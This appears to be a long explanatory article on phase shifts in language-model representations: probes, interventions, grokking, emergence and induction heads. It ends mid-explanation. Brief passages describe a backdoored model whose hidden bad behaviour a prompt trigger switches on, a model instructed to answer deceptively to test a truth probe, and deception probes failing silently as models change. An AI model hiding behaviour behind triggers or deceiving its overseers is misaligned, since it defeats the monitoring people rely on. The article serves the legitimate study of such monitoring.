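# Phase shifts in how AI systems represent knowledge, beliefs and values, and whether they can be predicted

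## How training builds representations, and how researchers read them

A phase shift in an AI system is a qualitative change in how the system represents what it knows, believes or values. Researchers study whether such shifts happen and whether anyone can predict them as part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and AI safety, the effort to keep capable systems from doing harm. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training procedure but don't write a model's knowledge in by hand, so researchers have to measure the model's internals to learn how it represents something.

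### Weights, activations and loss

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities through many layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, with connections running from layer to layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that each connection has a strength, called its weight, and that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. After training, the weights stay fixed and are the same for every user and prompt.

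Activations are the numbers that the units produce while the model processes one particular text. A new prompt gives new activations from the same weights. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these numbers have a convenient layout, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared channel. Each token position carries a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model, and each layer reads the list and adds something to it:

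$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the list after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Interpretability researchers call this list the residual stream. Because each layer adds to it, a researcher can examine what has accumulated after any layer.

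A loss is a number for how badly the model did. For next-token prediction the usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single token comes down to $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) pictures training as a walk down a landscape in which height is loss. For each weight $w$ an algorithm computes the slope, meaning how much the loss $L$ would rise if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

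$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

In gradient descent, if the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is 2 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.01, the weight drops by 0.02 and the loss by roughly 0.04. Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights together by working backwards from the output. Training then repeats the process on the next batch of text. The models in the Pythia suite, which researchers built to study training, each went through 143,000 such steps at about two million tokens a step.

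Gradient descent may well build a representation of a concept, such as plural nouns, Paris or truth, if having one lowers the loss. Nobody instructs the model to represent these concepts, and each representation takes whatever form the training updates happen to produce.

### What each stage of training rewards

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage adjusts the weights towards a different goal. Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most text and computing power. It "updates the model weights to minimize the cross-entropy loss" on next-token prediction over a massive number of documents (*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, 2026). The loss is lower when the model assigns more probability to the token that a human author (or another machine) actually wrote, whether or not the sentence was true or should have been written.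 The result is a base model, which continues text.

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual next step, normally uses the same kind of loss on different data. The model learns to imitate a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a whole answer, the answer is scored, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences between answers or from an automatic check. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open family of models, describes automatic checks in which a program compares mathematical answers with the known solution, and code is rewarded only if it passes every test case. These checks do not evaluate how the model reached its answer.

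Sources disagree about how much these later stages add. *Tracing LLM Behavior* cites evidence that common post-training methods mostly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first try, without fundamentally extending what the base model could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computing when the model is used. Both can be right, since reliability on the first try is very useful in practice. But they suggest looking for qualitative changes at different stages.

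### A representation as a direction

Suppose a model's activations were only three numbers long, and suppose a researcher records them for four film reviews, two that praise the film and two that pan it. (The numbers are invented.)

| Review | Activation | Score: 2 × first − third |
|---|---|---|
| Praise A | (3, 1, 2) | 4 |
| Praise B | (1, 3, 1) | 1 |
| Pan A | (1, 1, 3) | −1 |
| Pan B | (−1, 3, 2) | −4 |

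No single number separates favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. The first number is 1 in a review of each kind, the third is 2 in a review of each kind, and the second takes the same two values in both groups. A weighted sum of the three numbers does separate them. The weights are the average of the two favorable reviews' activations minus the average of the two unfavorable ones', which is (2, 0, −1). Multiplying each number in an activation by its weight and adding the results gives the score in the last column, which is positive for favorable reviews and negative for unfavorable ones. A new review with activation (4, 2, 3) scores 5, so the guess is that it is favorable.

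Those three weights are a probe of about the simplest kind. They also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and an activation's position along that direction measures how strongly the property is present. Researchers more often fit the weights by gradient descent on a few hundred or thousand labelled examples, but the result is still a set of weights that defines a direction. Barez and colleagues describe a case where averaging alone was enough. MacDiarmid and colleagues had a model with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switched on. A direction computed from a few pairs of unrelated yes-or-no exchanges separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly.

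The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version looks false, because several models represent the days of the week on something like a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version has plenty of support but is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues also warn that a result on one model may not hold for a model with different training data or a different architecture. The hypothesis matters for studying phase shifts because most of the instruments assume that concepts are directions. A model could change its representation of a concept from a line to a circle, and a linear probe would show only that the concept had become harder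 to read.

### What a probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list the ways that inferring use from a probe's success can go wrong. The probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information. A flexible enough probe can also fit noise, so careful studies train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels and report how much better the real one does.

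A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the model may represent the information in terms the researchers haven't tried. The best-known example comes from a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the researchers instead labelled each piece "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player to move.

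To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers interfere with it. In the toy example one can delete the sentiment direction from the new review (4, 2, 3) by subtracting (2, 0, −1), which leaves (2, 2, 4), with a score of exactly zero. In general, for an activation $h$ and a probe direction $w$, the deletion is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^{2}} \, w$$

The model then continues from the altered activation. If it can no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones, the direction contributed to that ability. Researchers can also add the direction to an activation, which is called steering. Adding it to the activation of Pan A gives (3, 1, 2), which happens to be the activation of Praise A. A third technique, activation patching, copies activations between prompts. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) illustrates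 it with landmarks. Researchers record what one component does while the model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, paste that into a run about the Colosseum, and check whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how far the features a truth probe reads differ from those the model uses to answer. They took a published probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, and instructed the model to answer true-or-false statements deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks an activation into many simpler features, only a few of them active at once. They ranked these features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only twelve features appeared in the top hundred of both lists. Removing features that appeared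 on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. When the rankings were made on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to about 12 per cent against 8.5. The finding that shared features matter more is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much more, and both come from a single probe on a single model.

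The effect of intervening along a probed direction can differ from model to model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports informative probes in both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along the probed direction had a large effect in Chameleon-7B but no selective effect in BAGEL, even when the researchers removed sixteen dimensions instead of one. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) sets a stricter standard for probes that read a quantity. Such a probe is "intervention-faithful" if shifting the represented value by a known amount moves the output to where it should be for the new value.

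Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that if deleting information has no effect, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, and that pushing activations along one direction can disturb several features at once. Still, an intervention with a specific, predicted effect is much better evidence than a probe score, so later claims about what a model "knows" or "believes" deserve more credit when they rest on such an intervention.

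### Three axes of change

A representation can change during training, across model sizes, or within a single prompt. Discussions of sudden change often conflate these.

Researchers track how a model changes during training by using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at chosen moments of a run. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, saved before training starts, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand steps to the end. The close early spacing is useful because a lot happens early. However, activations at two checkpoints need not share a coordinate system, and Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one checkpoint degrades at another. When its accuracy falls, the model may have stopped representing the property, or the direction that represents it may only have drifted. Researchers can avoid the drift problem by fitting a new probe at every checkpoint,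 but then they no longer know that each probe measures the same property.

A result from a single run may also be a fluke. The random seed, a number that starts off the random choices in a run, fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing it produces a different model from the same training setup. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine extra seeds at each of five model sizes, making fifty runs with the originals. The runs went through the same phases at about the same steps, and only two were abnormal, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in the loss. This is reassuring, but the largest size was only 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The makers of the original suite decided against repeated runs because 25 seeds would have cost around 10 million dollars (*Pythia*, 2023), and a leading system today costs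 hundreds of millions to develop from scratch. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) recommends using many seeds where possible, but also finds that instability across seeds appears early in training, so a few short runs can reveal much of it.

To study the effect of size, researchers compare finished models from one family, such as Pythia, whose models range from 14 million to 12 billion weights. Each model is trained separately from its own random start. If a 12-billion-weight model can do something that a 1-billion-weight model cannot, that does not show that anything abrupt happened during the training of either. Researchers also cannot directly reuse a direction from one model in the other, because the larger model's activation lists are usually longer.

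A model's representations can change within a single prompt even though its weights stay fixed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of examples, the false answers lay further along the "factual" direction than the true ones. They then fitted a more robust direction that still worked on opposite day. In a role-played conversation about machine consciousness, however, the order of true and false answers along this direction also reversed for questions on that topic, while basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. They suspect that the model takes on a role the conversation suggests. A probe reading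 taken at the start of a chat may therefore not hold twenty messages later.

This matters for safety because a test applies to one set of weights, and developers keep changing the weights. They continue training, add another round of reinforcement learning, or use what they learned from a small model to plan a large one. Old test results remain a fair guide if the next version does the same things somewhat better. But Barez and colleagues argue that if a capability can appear after a small increase in scale or training time, tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. Tools that read a model's internal representations have the same problem. A probe for deception that worked on last month's checkpoint will still return a score on this month's, even if the model now represents deception differently, and researchers can't tell from the score alone that anything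 is wrong.

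## What would count as a qualitative change

A deception probe fails without warning when the model has begun to represent deception differently, so we need to define what counts as a different representation. A change in representation is a phase shift only if it does more than make the model better at the same thing, but it can be slow or fast, expected or not. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" just as broadly, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or representations, and don't assume that the two shift together or suddenly. Our definition requires a change in representation, so a sudden change in behaviour is a reason to look for a phase shift but doesn't prove that one has happened.

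### Qualitative, abrupt and unpredicted

Discussions of sudden leaps in AI usually conflate three properties, each of which can occur without the other two. A change is qualitative if the model develops a different kind of representation. It is abrupt if it happens within a small part of the training run or of the range of model sizes. It is unpredicted if nobody forecast it from earlier evidence.

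*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) describes a qualitative change that is gradual and that theory predicts. Guo, Liu and Gore trained small networks to compress 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time, into a much shorter list of $m$ numbers and then reconstruct the original. There are more features than dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. When $m$ is small, some features get a direction of substantial length and the rest get almost nothing, although all of them are equally common and equally important. As $m$ increases, the share of features with a direction rises continuously until every feature has one. The change is qualitative because a network that ignores some features differs in kind from one that represents all of them.

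A measure of performance can jump abruptly even when nothing in the networks has changed in kind. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deliberately produced such a jump in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They trained simple image-compressing networks of increasing size, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the count rose sharply at a particular size for some cutoffs.

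A change can also be surprising without involving a jump or a new kind of representation. Barez and colleagues cite work by Borkar and colleagues (2025) in which deleting personal details from the training data could increase memorisation of the details that remained. This is surprising because someone who deletes such details would expect the model to memorise fewer of them, but the model was still doing more of something it already did.

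A change can also have more than one of these properties. The formation of induction heads, components that copy repeated patterns, is both abrupt and qualitative, yet *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* gives a simple equation for its timing from batch size and context size. Distinguishing the properties is useful because they call for different precautions. An abrupt change calls for closely spaced checkpoints, and a qualitative one calls for new probes, even if everyone expected it.

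### Four kinds of change

| Change | What to measure | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | Whether a probe reads the property at the later checkpoint but not the earlier one, and whether deleting it harms the answers | A differently labelled probe reads it at the earlier checkpoint too, or the model makes no use of it |
| New algorithm for the same task | Which intermediate results the answer depends on, and what the model does where the two algorithms disagree | Matching interventions have the same effects before and after |
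| New format or geometry | The shape of the representation, in numbers that rotation and rescaling leave unchanged | A rotation or rescaling turns the old representation into the new one |
| New ontology | Whether many concepts change together, and whether the old ones can still be recovered | A simple translation connects the old concepts to the new |

The rows run from shallow to deep, with each change tending to break more of a researcher's tools than the last. Old probes may still work after a new feature forms. After a change of algorithm, they may still detect the same property, but the model's answer may no longer depend on it. A change of geometry can stop the probes from working, and a change of ontology can make the labels used to train them useless.

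*New features* are the easiest kind of change to establish. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) followed models learning tasks such as binary addition. During long stretches when the loss barely moved, the models formed features for intermediate results, such as the carry bit. Experiments that removed these features confirmed that the models needed them to solve the tasks. It's harder to show that a feature was absent earlier. In the Othello model, someone who probed early checkpoints only for "black" and "white", and later ones for "mine" and "yours", could easily have mistaken an existing feature for a new one.

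*A new algorithm* can leave every score on familiar examples unchanged. A model that has memorised a table of sums and a model that carries digits agree on every sum in the table, so the test is a sum outside it. Barez and colleagues also describe a test on the weights. Take checkpoints A and B, mix their weights in varying proportions, and measure the loss of each mixture:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

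If the loss rises and then falls along the path between two checkpoints, they probably use different mechanisms. This inference rests on a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues (2023), which makes an exception for humps that disappear when interchangeable units are renumbered. A flat path doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same, because it can also connect checkpoints with different mechanisms. A change in which components perform a task isn't enough to show a qualitative change either, since Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that the same algorithm can persist when different components take over.

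To detect *a new geometry*, researchers need measures that the drift of directions between checkpoints cannot affect. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, use two. One is how far a document's average activation lies from the average of other documents, relative to the spread of activations within the document. The other is how many dimensions that spread occupies. If the variances along independent directions are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the effective number of dimensions is

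$$d = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Variances of 3, 3 and 3 give exactly three dimensions. Variances of 7, 1 and 1 give about 1.6, because most of the variation lies along one line.

In eight trained models from five families, both measures settled into the same small region as text passed through the layers. In networks with random weights, they mostly drifted out of it. Song and colleagues also examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The share of deep-layer states inside the region was almost zero at step 256 and a large majority at step 512, still very early in the run. Pythia has no checkpoint in between, so the change may have taken all 256 steps or only a few. The states also lay inside the region at step 0, but a further measure showed that they were only passing through. Each layer's movement partly continues the previous layer's in untrained networks, but not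 in trained ones. This is decent evidence of an early change in geometry, but it comes from one run, and the measures describe how the model represents whole documents rather than any particular concept.

*A new ontology* is the hardest of these changes to define. An ontology is the set of concepts in which a model describes the world. Chemists changed theirs when they gave up phlogiston, a substance that supposedly left burning things, in favour of oxygen, which combines with them. Nothing in the new chemistry corresponds to phlogiston. The equivalent in a model would be that newly trained probes, even flexible ones, fail for a whole family of old concepts, while the model's predictions about the same situations stay as good or improve. The Othello model doesn't qualify, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" and "yours" into black and white without loss. Nobody seems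 to have demonstrated a change of ontology in a language model. There is no agreed test for one, partly because probes need labelled examples, and people can't label examples of a concept they don't have. Such a change would still matter, if only because a goal tied to the old concepts might lose its clear meaning.

### What carries over from physics

Physicists define phase transitions more strictly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises the definition in terms of two quantities. The control parameter is what the experimenter varies, such as temperature. The order parameter is a large-scale quantity that describes the state of the system, such as density. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps at a critical value of the control parameter, as the density of water does when it boils. In a continuous transition,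 the order parameter grows smoothly from zero, without a jump, once the control parameter passes the critical value.

The third ingredient is size. In a finite system, averages change smoothly, and a transition is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. A kettle holds so many water molecules that boiling looks perfectly sharp.

Guo and colleagues' toy networks have all three ingredients. The control parameter is the width $m$, and the order parameter is the share of features that the network represents. The size limit is one where the width and the number of active features are both large but far smaller than the total number of features. Their argument for the critical width compares two costs. Write $n$ for the number of features and $\bar{E}$ for the average number active at once. Up to constant factors, leaving a feature out costs $\bar{E}/n$ at any width. Including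 it costs $(\bar{E}^2/nm)\log(n/\bar{E})$, because the overlapping directions interfere with each other, and this cost shrinks as the network widens. The costs are equal at

$$m^{*} \sim \bar{E}\,\log\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

With 50 of 10,000 features active, the right-hand side is about 265, and with 100 active it is about 460. The constant factor is uncertain, but the critical width grew as predicted in the trained networks.

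Language models fit the definition less well. When a physicist sets a temperature, the system has time to settle. Guo and colleagues similarly trained each network until it stopped improving, so width is a control parameter in the full sense. Song and colleagues instead use the training step, and a model at step 300 hasn't settled. Hong and Hong cite a review in which Bahri and colleagues caution that deep learning operates far from equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor there.

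Order parameters carry over better, provided that researchers can explain why a particular number describes the model's state. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare and proposed the coherence of its words as an order parameter. Several statistics of its output shifted together early in training, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is evidence about the model's output rather than its representations.

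The size limit hardly carries over. Researchers could at least check whether a change gets sharper in larger models, as one would expect of a real transition. Song and colleagues expect the boundary between their two regions to narrow in deeper networks, but they have not yet shown this.

### Whether the jump is in the model or in the metric

Most of the argument about sudden change has concerned test scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. The paper called this pattern a phase transition and said nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models.

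Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring could produce the jump. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and a question counts only when all $L$ tokens of the answer are right, then the score is roughly $p^L$. For answers of 20 tokens:

| Per-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12.2% |
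| 0.95 | 1 | 35.8% |

Per-token accuracy rises in equal steps, and the number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps. The exact-match score goes from about 1 per cent to 36 per cent, with most of the gain at the end. A small test makes this look even more dramatic. On 50 questions, a model with a true score of 1.2 per cent gets every one wrong more than half the time, so a real but weak ability shows up as zero. (The calculation treats errors on different tokens as independent. They aren't, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.)

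"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from how the ability is measured. Rescoring the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens showed smooth improvement with model size, and adding test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. Of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 per cent appeared under two metrics. These were exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the correct option gets the highest probability.

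Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already falling in small models whose scores were flat. They doubted that this fully explained emergence, because it also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that the multiple-choice grade also has a threshold.

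Later work addressed this challenge by using metrics that have no threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams by the probability each checkpoint gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. This shows that the curve bends at that value, but not necessarily that performance jumps there.

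*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) has more direct evidence. The researchers trained models that differed only in their random seed to do addition, then tested them on sums of unfamiliar length. For each model, they recorded the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which is a continuous measure. The results still fell into separate clusters, which should have merged if the threshold in the scoring had been their only cause.

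*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The formula divides the total gain by the size of a typical step between models. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the result is 85 divided by 10, or 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent even though the final step is 70 points. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the 92 per cent figure, which comes from a list compiled by hand.

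Single training runs also provide evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) that groups examples by how the loss on each changes during training. The method finds concepts that a model learns abruptly while the overall loss curve shows no sudden change. The jump in Pythia-1.4B's geometry doesn't depend on a test score either.

Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the published curves, and they never claimed that real emergence was impossible. But their rescoring provides little evidence about phase shifts, because it uses only a model's outputs. A model whose per-token accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.95 may have refined one method throughout or switched to a better one halfway, and the table above would look the same in both cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence should survive changes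 of metric, data and prompt, as well as a check of the mechanism. For a phase shift, the mechanism check matters most. Jumps in exact-match scores can still matter in practice, since a line of code with one wrong token may not run.

### Smooth parts, abrupt totals and hidden changes

Behaviour can change abruptly even when no single component does. According to Barez and colleagues, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) found that many attention heads gradually learned to copy in controlled settings. Their contributions largely added up, and the sharp change came from their combined effect.

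An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 50 heads each add an amount $a$ to the score of the correct next token, and that a wrong token starts with a lead of 25. With only these two candidates, the model gives the correct one a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,25 - 50a}}$$

If $a$ grows steadily from 0 to 1 over training, the probability climbs from 12 to 88 per cent while $a$ goes from 0.46 to 0.54, which is 8 per cent of the run. A researcher who looked for the head that caused the jump would find 50 heads, each growing at the same pace as before.

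A gradual change like this can still be a phase shift. By the end of training, the model has a mechanism for copying that it lacked at the start, and this mechanism is a new algorithm even though it took a long time to form. The change can't be dated to a single training step, but the definition doesn't require that.

Conversely, a model's internals can reorganise while its behaviour stays the same. The formation of carry bits during a flat stretch of loss counts as a phase shift, because the model gained a feature it later needed. When one set of heads takes over an unchanged algorithm from another, the change is not qualitative, even though the internals differ greatly between the two checkpoints.

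*Silent collapse* is harder to classify. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) defines it for systems that learn in repeated rounds. Their predictions and representations become less diverse while loss and accuracy on held-out data hold steady or improve, and visible failures come later. This narrowing is at first a change of degree, but it becomes a phase shift if the model loses a feature altogether. Researchers could establish such a loss by reversing the test for a new feature, showing that a probe can read the property at the earlier checkpoint but no reasonable probe can read it at the later one.

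## Why gradual training can produce abrupt change

Gradient descent changes each weight only slightly at every step, so it isn't obvious how training could make a model's behaviour change suddenly. Researchers have traced two such changes to the components responsible. In grokking, a small network begins to answer unseen questions correctly long after it has memorised its training examples. When induction heads form, a language model becomes able to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. The basic findings on both date from 2022 and 2023, and later work has changed how researchers interpret them. Researchers have also proposed mathematical theories of why gradual training produces sudden changes, but they have tested these mostly on networks far smaller than any commercial model.

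### Grokking on modular arithmetic

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not tell from the symbols which numbers were larger. They trained it on half of all possible equations and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the training equations was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalising to the unseen equations until about step 100,000, and its accuracy on them took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Between roughly step 100 and step 100,000, the loss on unseen equations rose, which researchers would normally treat as a reason to stop training.

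The delay before a network generalises depends heavily on the amount of training data. With a large training set, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rises together. Near the smallest workable set, the delay grows quickly as data is removed. On a task of combining permutations, one per cent less data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. For one of the more complicated formulas, the network never generalised, even when trained on 95 per cent of the equations.

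Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number $a$ by the cosine and sine of an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The attention and MLP parts then combine the two inputs by a school trigonometric identity. If $\alpha$ stands for the first number's angle and $\beta$ for the second's, the identity is

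$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

The output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ over a few frequencies $w_k$. For the right answer, every angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1.

The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would not be enough, because a wrong candidate can score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, since 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same candidate has a cosine of −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong candidate scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

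Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses these five frequencies by removing parts of its output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent.

They could then track how far the mechanism had formed during training, using two progress measures computed from the network's internals. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data with those five removed, so it measures how well the network would do by memory alone.

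| Stage | Epochs (passes through the training data) | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; test loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Training and test loss stay flat; excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly; the total size of the weights falls sharply |

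For 8,000 epochs, the general method developed without a visible change in either the training or the test loss. Performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly afterwards, as the memorised answers disappeared and stopped interfering. By the definition used here, the phase shift is the network's change from a lookup table to an algorithm, which was slow and mostly complete before the abrupt improvement that gave grokking its name. Nanda and colleagues couldn't have predicted when the jump would come, however, because they needed the finished network to find the five frequencies and had no general theory of when such jumps occur.

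### Why the memorised answers disappear

Weight decay drove the change in Nanda and colleagues' experiments. This common addition to training shrinks every weight a little at each step. With their settings, it shrank weights by 0.1 per cent per step, so a weight that no longer helped to reduce the loss would fall to about 37 per cent of its size in 1,000 steps. Once the training loss is near zero, it does little to change the network, but weight decay still pushes the network towards whichever solution needs smaller weights.

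*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) develops this into an account of competing circuits. A circuit is efficient if it can produce confident correct answers with small weights. Memorising needs more weight for each extra example, while a general algorithm needs the same amount however many examples there are. In an invented example, memorising needs 1 unit of weight per example and the algorithm needs 900 in total. Memorising then needs less weight with 500 examples, but the algorithm needs much less with 3,800. The network still memorises first, because memorising is quicker to learn. Grokking happens when the circuit that is slower to learn is also more efficient.

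This account deserves to be taken seriously because it led to new predictions that came true. A network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it is trained further on a dataset below the critical size. With a dataset near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and test accuracy should settle at an intermediate level. Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed both effects, which Varma and colleagues named ungrokking and semi-grokking.

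Varma and colleagues concluded that the idea of a single critical size is oversimplified. They found test accuracy of about 0.7 with roughly 2,000 examples in a semi-grokking run, but with only 800 to 1,000 in ungrokking runs, whereas a single critical size should have given similar figures. Their explanation was that the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. A threshold calculated only from the efficiency of the memorising and generalising circuits would therefore leave out some of what determines the outcome.

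Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking either. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run, whereas the networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). Noise from training on small batches may supply some of that pressure, since Power and colleagues found that adding noise improved generalisation. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) emphasises the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only within a certain range, so a network that starts with large weights fits its training data quickly and then drifts slowly towards the range where it generalises. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. The long delay therefore depends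 partly on how the experimenter sets up the run.

A late jump in test accuracy can occur even in systems with no circuits. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts new values from their similarity to known ones. The jump alone is therefore poor evidence of a phase shift, and the case for one in modular addition depends on the reverse-engineered algorithm.

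*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings led networks to learn different circuits for modular addition. One-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for arithmetic modulo 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The paper proposes that these circuits are different implementations of a single abstract algorithm.

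Modular multiplication had looked like an exception because earlier analyses found a dense mixture of all the frequencies instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mixture came from using the wrong mathematical tool. In modular arithmetic, as in ordinary arithmetic, multiplying powers of a number means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 2 × 6 = 12 leaves remainder 5. When the analysis starts from the exponents, the network's representation becomes sparse and the algorithm turns out to be addition again. Power and colleagues had pointed out four years earlier that modular addition and multiplication are the same task up to relabelling for a network that sees only symbols. A researcher who tracked only ordinary frequencies during training would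 have missed the orderly structure.

### Induction heads

The other well-understood case comes from language models themselves. After the sequence A B C A B, a model that exploits the repetition should predict C. Olsson and colleagues studied how models come to do this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position, and copies information from wherever the two match. Two heads in different layers can continue the sequence as follows:

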